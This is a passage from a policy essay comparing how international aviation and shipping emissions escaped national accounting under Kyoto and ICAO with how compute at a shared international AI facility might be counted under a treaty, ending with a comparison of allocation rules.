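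Between 2001 and 2007, ICAO ruled out or restricted several ways to limit aviation emissions. In 2001 its environmental committee dropped work on a CO2 standard for aircraft, partly because airlines already had a commercial reason to save fuel. In 2004 the committee set aside a global emissions trading scheme for aviation alone, and the assembly urged states not to impose emissions charges before 2007. The 2007 assembly then voted that a state could include foreign airlines in its trading scheme only by mutual agreement. The agency's reluctance may have been a result of excluding these emissions from national totals, rather than an alternative to the accounting explanation. Delegates would have had more reason to support limits if their governments had been required to count the emissions.

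In *Left on the High Seas*, a study for the environmental group WWF, Faber and Rensma (2008) mainly blamed the dispute over the duties of poorer states, but also the way governments had divided the talks. ICAO and the IMO discussed measures, the climate convention's technical committee discussed allocation, and no forum had a settled role in discussing targets. Allocating the emissions would not have ended the dispute, because developing countries had no targets.

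The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, and even the size of the growth is uncertain. Faber and Rensma, using International Energy Agency data, put the rise in international aviation's emissions between 1990 and 2005 at 36 per cent, while EDGAR's current series puts it at 65 per cent. Some states could not tell domestic fuel from international fuel and recorded all of it under one heading. The exclusion probably did weaken the limits, because governments with binding targets didn't have to make up for the growth. But it was one of several causes, and quite possibly not the largest.

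Better evidence comes from how the same government treats domestic and international flights. China objected to ICAO's climate goals for about fifteen years. Yet China plans to bring domestic aviation into its carbon market and cap the emissions by 2027, according to Transport & Environment's *State of European Transport 2026* (2026). Those flights emit nearly 85 million tonnes a year, more than all the aviation in the EU's carbon market. Europe has likewise priced emissions from flights within its borders and exempted long-haul flights. Transport & Environment's *Flying blind* reports that none of the ten most polluting routes from Europe falls under the carbon market, and that airlines paid an effective 23 euros a tonne when the average allowance price was 73 euros.

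Foreign opposition probably explains more of this pattern than the layout of an inventory does. But the two are connected, because a government that has accepted an activity as its own has less need to ask other governments before limiting it.

### What carries over to compute

No published study seems to have applied this record to a shared AI facility, so any likenesses are a matter of judgement. One likeness is the conflict between promoting an activity and limiting it. The Chicago Convention requires ICAO to foster the development of air transport, and the Kyoto Protocol later called on governments to limit aviation's emissions through ICAO. The director of a shared facility would face a similar conflict, because members would judge the facility largely by the models it produced. In 2001, ICAO's committee reasoned that airlines saved fuel anyway. A facility's staff could argue just as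 sincerely that they already train carefully and don't need a numerical limit. The conflict would be sharpest in a design like MAGIC, in which the facility also sets the limit for everyone else.

Kyoto required governments to work through ICAO and the IMO but didn't specify how much to cut emissions, so for years they could answer criticism by pointing to meetings there. A treaty that required members to "pursue the responsible use of compute through the facility's board" would give them the same excuse. Dividing the talks would make this worse, because if a conference of all the parties negotiated national quotas while the facility's board planned its research, each could assume that the other was monitoring the facility's total compute use.

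States would also be tempted to shift computing work to the unlimited account. Some national statistics already make similar shifting possible in transport, because they classify fuel by the airline's nationality instead of the flight's route. Members of a shared facility would have more to gain, because advanced training might use most of a national compute quota, whereas bunker fuel accounts for a small part of most countries' emissions.

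Finally, separate rules are hard to reopen. The instruction to list bunker fuel separately was provisional in 1994. ICAO's three-year pause on emissions charges was still in force five years later. Supporters of each rule could keep it just by preventing agreement on a replacement. A facility's allowance would gain defenders in the same way, starting with its own staff and the ministries whose projects ran there.

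### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the differences between a shared facility and international transport make a repeat of the gap less likely. Ships and aircraft spend much of their time outside any state's territory, and Faber and Rensma note that a cap on territorial emissions would therefore miss most shipping emissions. A shared facility would have one site and one operator, and it couldn't avoid a rule by registering in another country, as a ship can.

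The shared facility's chips would also be easy to count, but that might not be enough to prevent an accountability gap, because decades of published estimates did not close the one for bunker fuel.

The members' control of the budget matters more. Passengers and shippers, not governments, pay for the growth of international aviation. A facility's members would have to pay for new chips and electricity, so their finance ministries would limit its growth even if the treaty didn't. Growing from 100 units to 759 in five years, as in the invented example, would cost them a great deal. This restraint would weaken if the facility sold its models or rented out its machines, since the revenue could then pay for growth. It would also fail if the members wanted the growth, and other states would most need a limit in that case.

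The exemption may also be the purpose of the treaty, as it is for MAGIC. Nobody claimed that leaving international flights out of national totals helped the climate, but if MAGIC's supporters are right, there is a good reason to keep the facility's compute outside national quotas.

A good purpose doesn't determine how much compute the facility needs or who should be accountable for it. Like an exemption for safety research, Kyoto's exemption for operations under the UN Charter was deliberate, and very few states report emissions from those operations. A treaty that exempts a facility for safety research can still state how much compute the research may use.

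Compute is also the harder case because a trained model, unlike a tonne of CO2, can be copied and taken off the site. Suppose A, B and C use 60 units to train one model together and divide those units by share of funding, so that A counts 30, B 18 and C 12. Each then has a model that it would have needed 60 units to train alone, and can adapt it at home with much less compute. The accounts would balance at 60 units, although the members had gained what would otherwise have taken 180. Pooling is meant to achieve this, and it may be a good reason to build the facility. But quotas would then be a weaker guide to what each state could do, so the treaty would need rules on who may take a model away.

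The other difference is that using less compute elsewhere can't make up for one dangerous run. Kyoto's penalty was based on the idea that a state could compensate for an excess by emitting less later, which is roughly true of CO2. If a run of 30 units produced a system that its operators couldn't control, deducting 39 units from the members' next quotas wouldn't fix the problem. National quotas have the same weakness, so this isn't a specific objection to a shared facility, but any compute account also needs a rule for individual runs.

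Aviation has such a rule in safety law, though not in climate policy. Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness that its state of registry has issued or accepted. Regulators would not let an airline make up for a crash by flying less the following year. This certificate is a closer precedent for the danger in a single training run than anything in carbon accounting.

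### The case for one regulator

The strongest defence of a separate account is that a single regulator can apply one rule to the whole activity, so nothing is counted twice and states don't have to argue over shares. Faber and Rensma judged that a uniform policy for all ships would cover more emissions than allocation by route and would be harder to evade. A supporter could add that Kyoto might have failed if governments had insisted on allocating bunker fuel first. A compute treaty that waited for agreed shares might also never be signed.

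When governments account separately for a shared activity, their accounts overlap, as they do under the British and EU rules for ships. A single ledger for the shared compute facility would avoid this.

Faber and Rensma were recommending a policy, but in 1997 governments created the separate account without one. ICAO then took nineteen years to agree on a scheme for aviation, and the IMO still has no charge on shipping emissions. The dispute over shares continued inside both agencies as an argument about whether poorer states should face the same rules. A facility's members would likewise argue over computing time and the size of the next allowance.

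Separate accounts also create confusion. The EU's inventory shows net emissions 40 per cent below 1990 levels, and its 2030 target is a 55 per cent cut. The European Environment Agency warns in *The EU has cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 40% since 1990* that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the target includes a share of international transport emissions.

The defence also conflates regulating a facility with allocating its compute. States can have a single regulator for the facility and still divide its compute among their quotas. One inspector would certify the total, and a formula in the treaty would split it so that the shares always added up to the total. Dividing emissions from bunker fuel was hard because nearly two hundred states and thousands of carriers were involved. Dividing compute would be much easier for three funders that have already agreed how to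 split the bill. If they still refused to divide it, a separate allowance with a fixed limit would be better than no treaty.

### Which rule comes closest to the gap

The record suggests asking which state gives something up when the facility grows, and whether that state can influence the growth. In the table's four-state example, the facility's use rises by 10 units, and the treaty allows the increase.

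| Rule | Quota given up | Can that state influence the facility? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the use among the funders | A 5, B 3, C 2 | Yes |
| Charge the host | D 10 | Only through the power supply, unless the treaty gives it a vote |
| Separate allowance inside the cap | A 4, B 3, C 2, D 1 | A, B and C can; D mostly can't |
| Separate allowance outside the cap | None | No state gives anything up |

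The best option is to divide the facility's compute use among its funders, particularly if each state also counts its own computing jobs there in full. That use would then count toward national totals, as road transport emissions do. The facility might still grow, as road emissions did in Europe, but the states that chose the growth would have to use less compute at home.

A separate allowance inside the cap looks nearly as good in the example only because the three funders hold 90 per cent of the quotas. If they held 20 per cent, they would give up 2 units of their own to get 10 more units of joint work, and other states would give up the other 8. Most of those states would each lose too little to fight over. The rule therefore needs a ceiling that the funders can't raise by themselves.

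Counting the facility's compute against the host's allowance makes a specific state responsible, but usually the wrong one if D, as host, has neither a vote nor compensation. D could object to a training run by switching off the whole facility, but this is crude because it would stop every other run too.

A separate allowance outside the cap comes closest to repeating the gap, because little except cost would limit the facility's growth. A fixed ceiling would solve this in principle, but states outside the facility would have less reason to defend it, because they would keep their full quotas even if the facility exceeded it.

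If a treaty sets only a per-run threshold, as MAGIC and the MIRI draft do, there are no quotas to count compute against, so none of the four rules applies. The relevant precedent is then the airworthiness certificate, and the main question is who would have to approve a run before it started.
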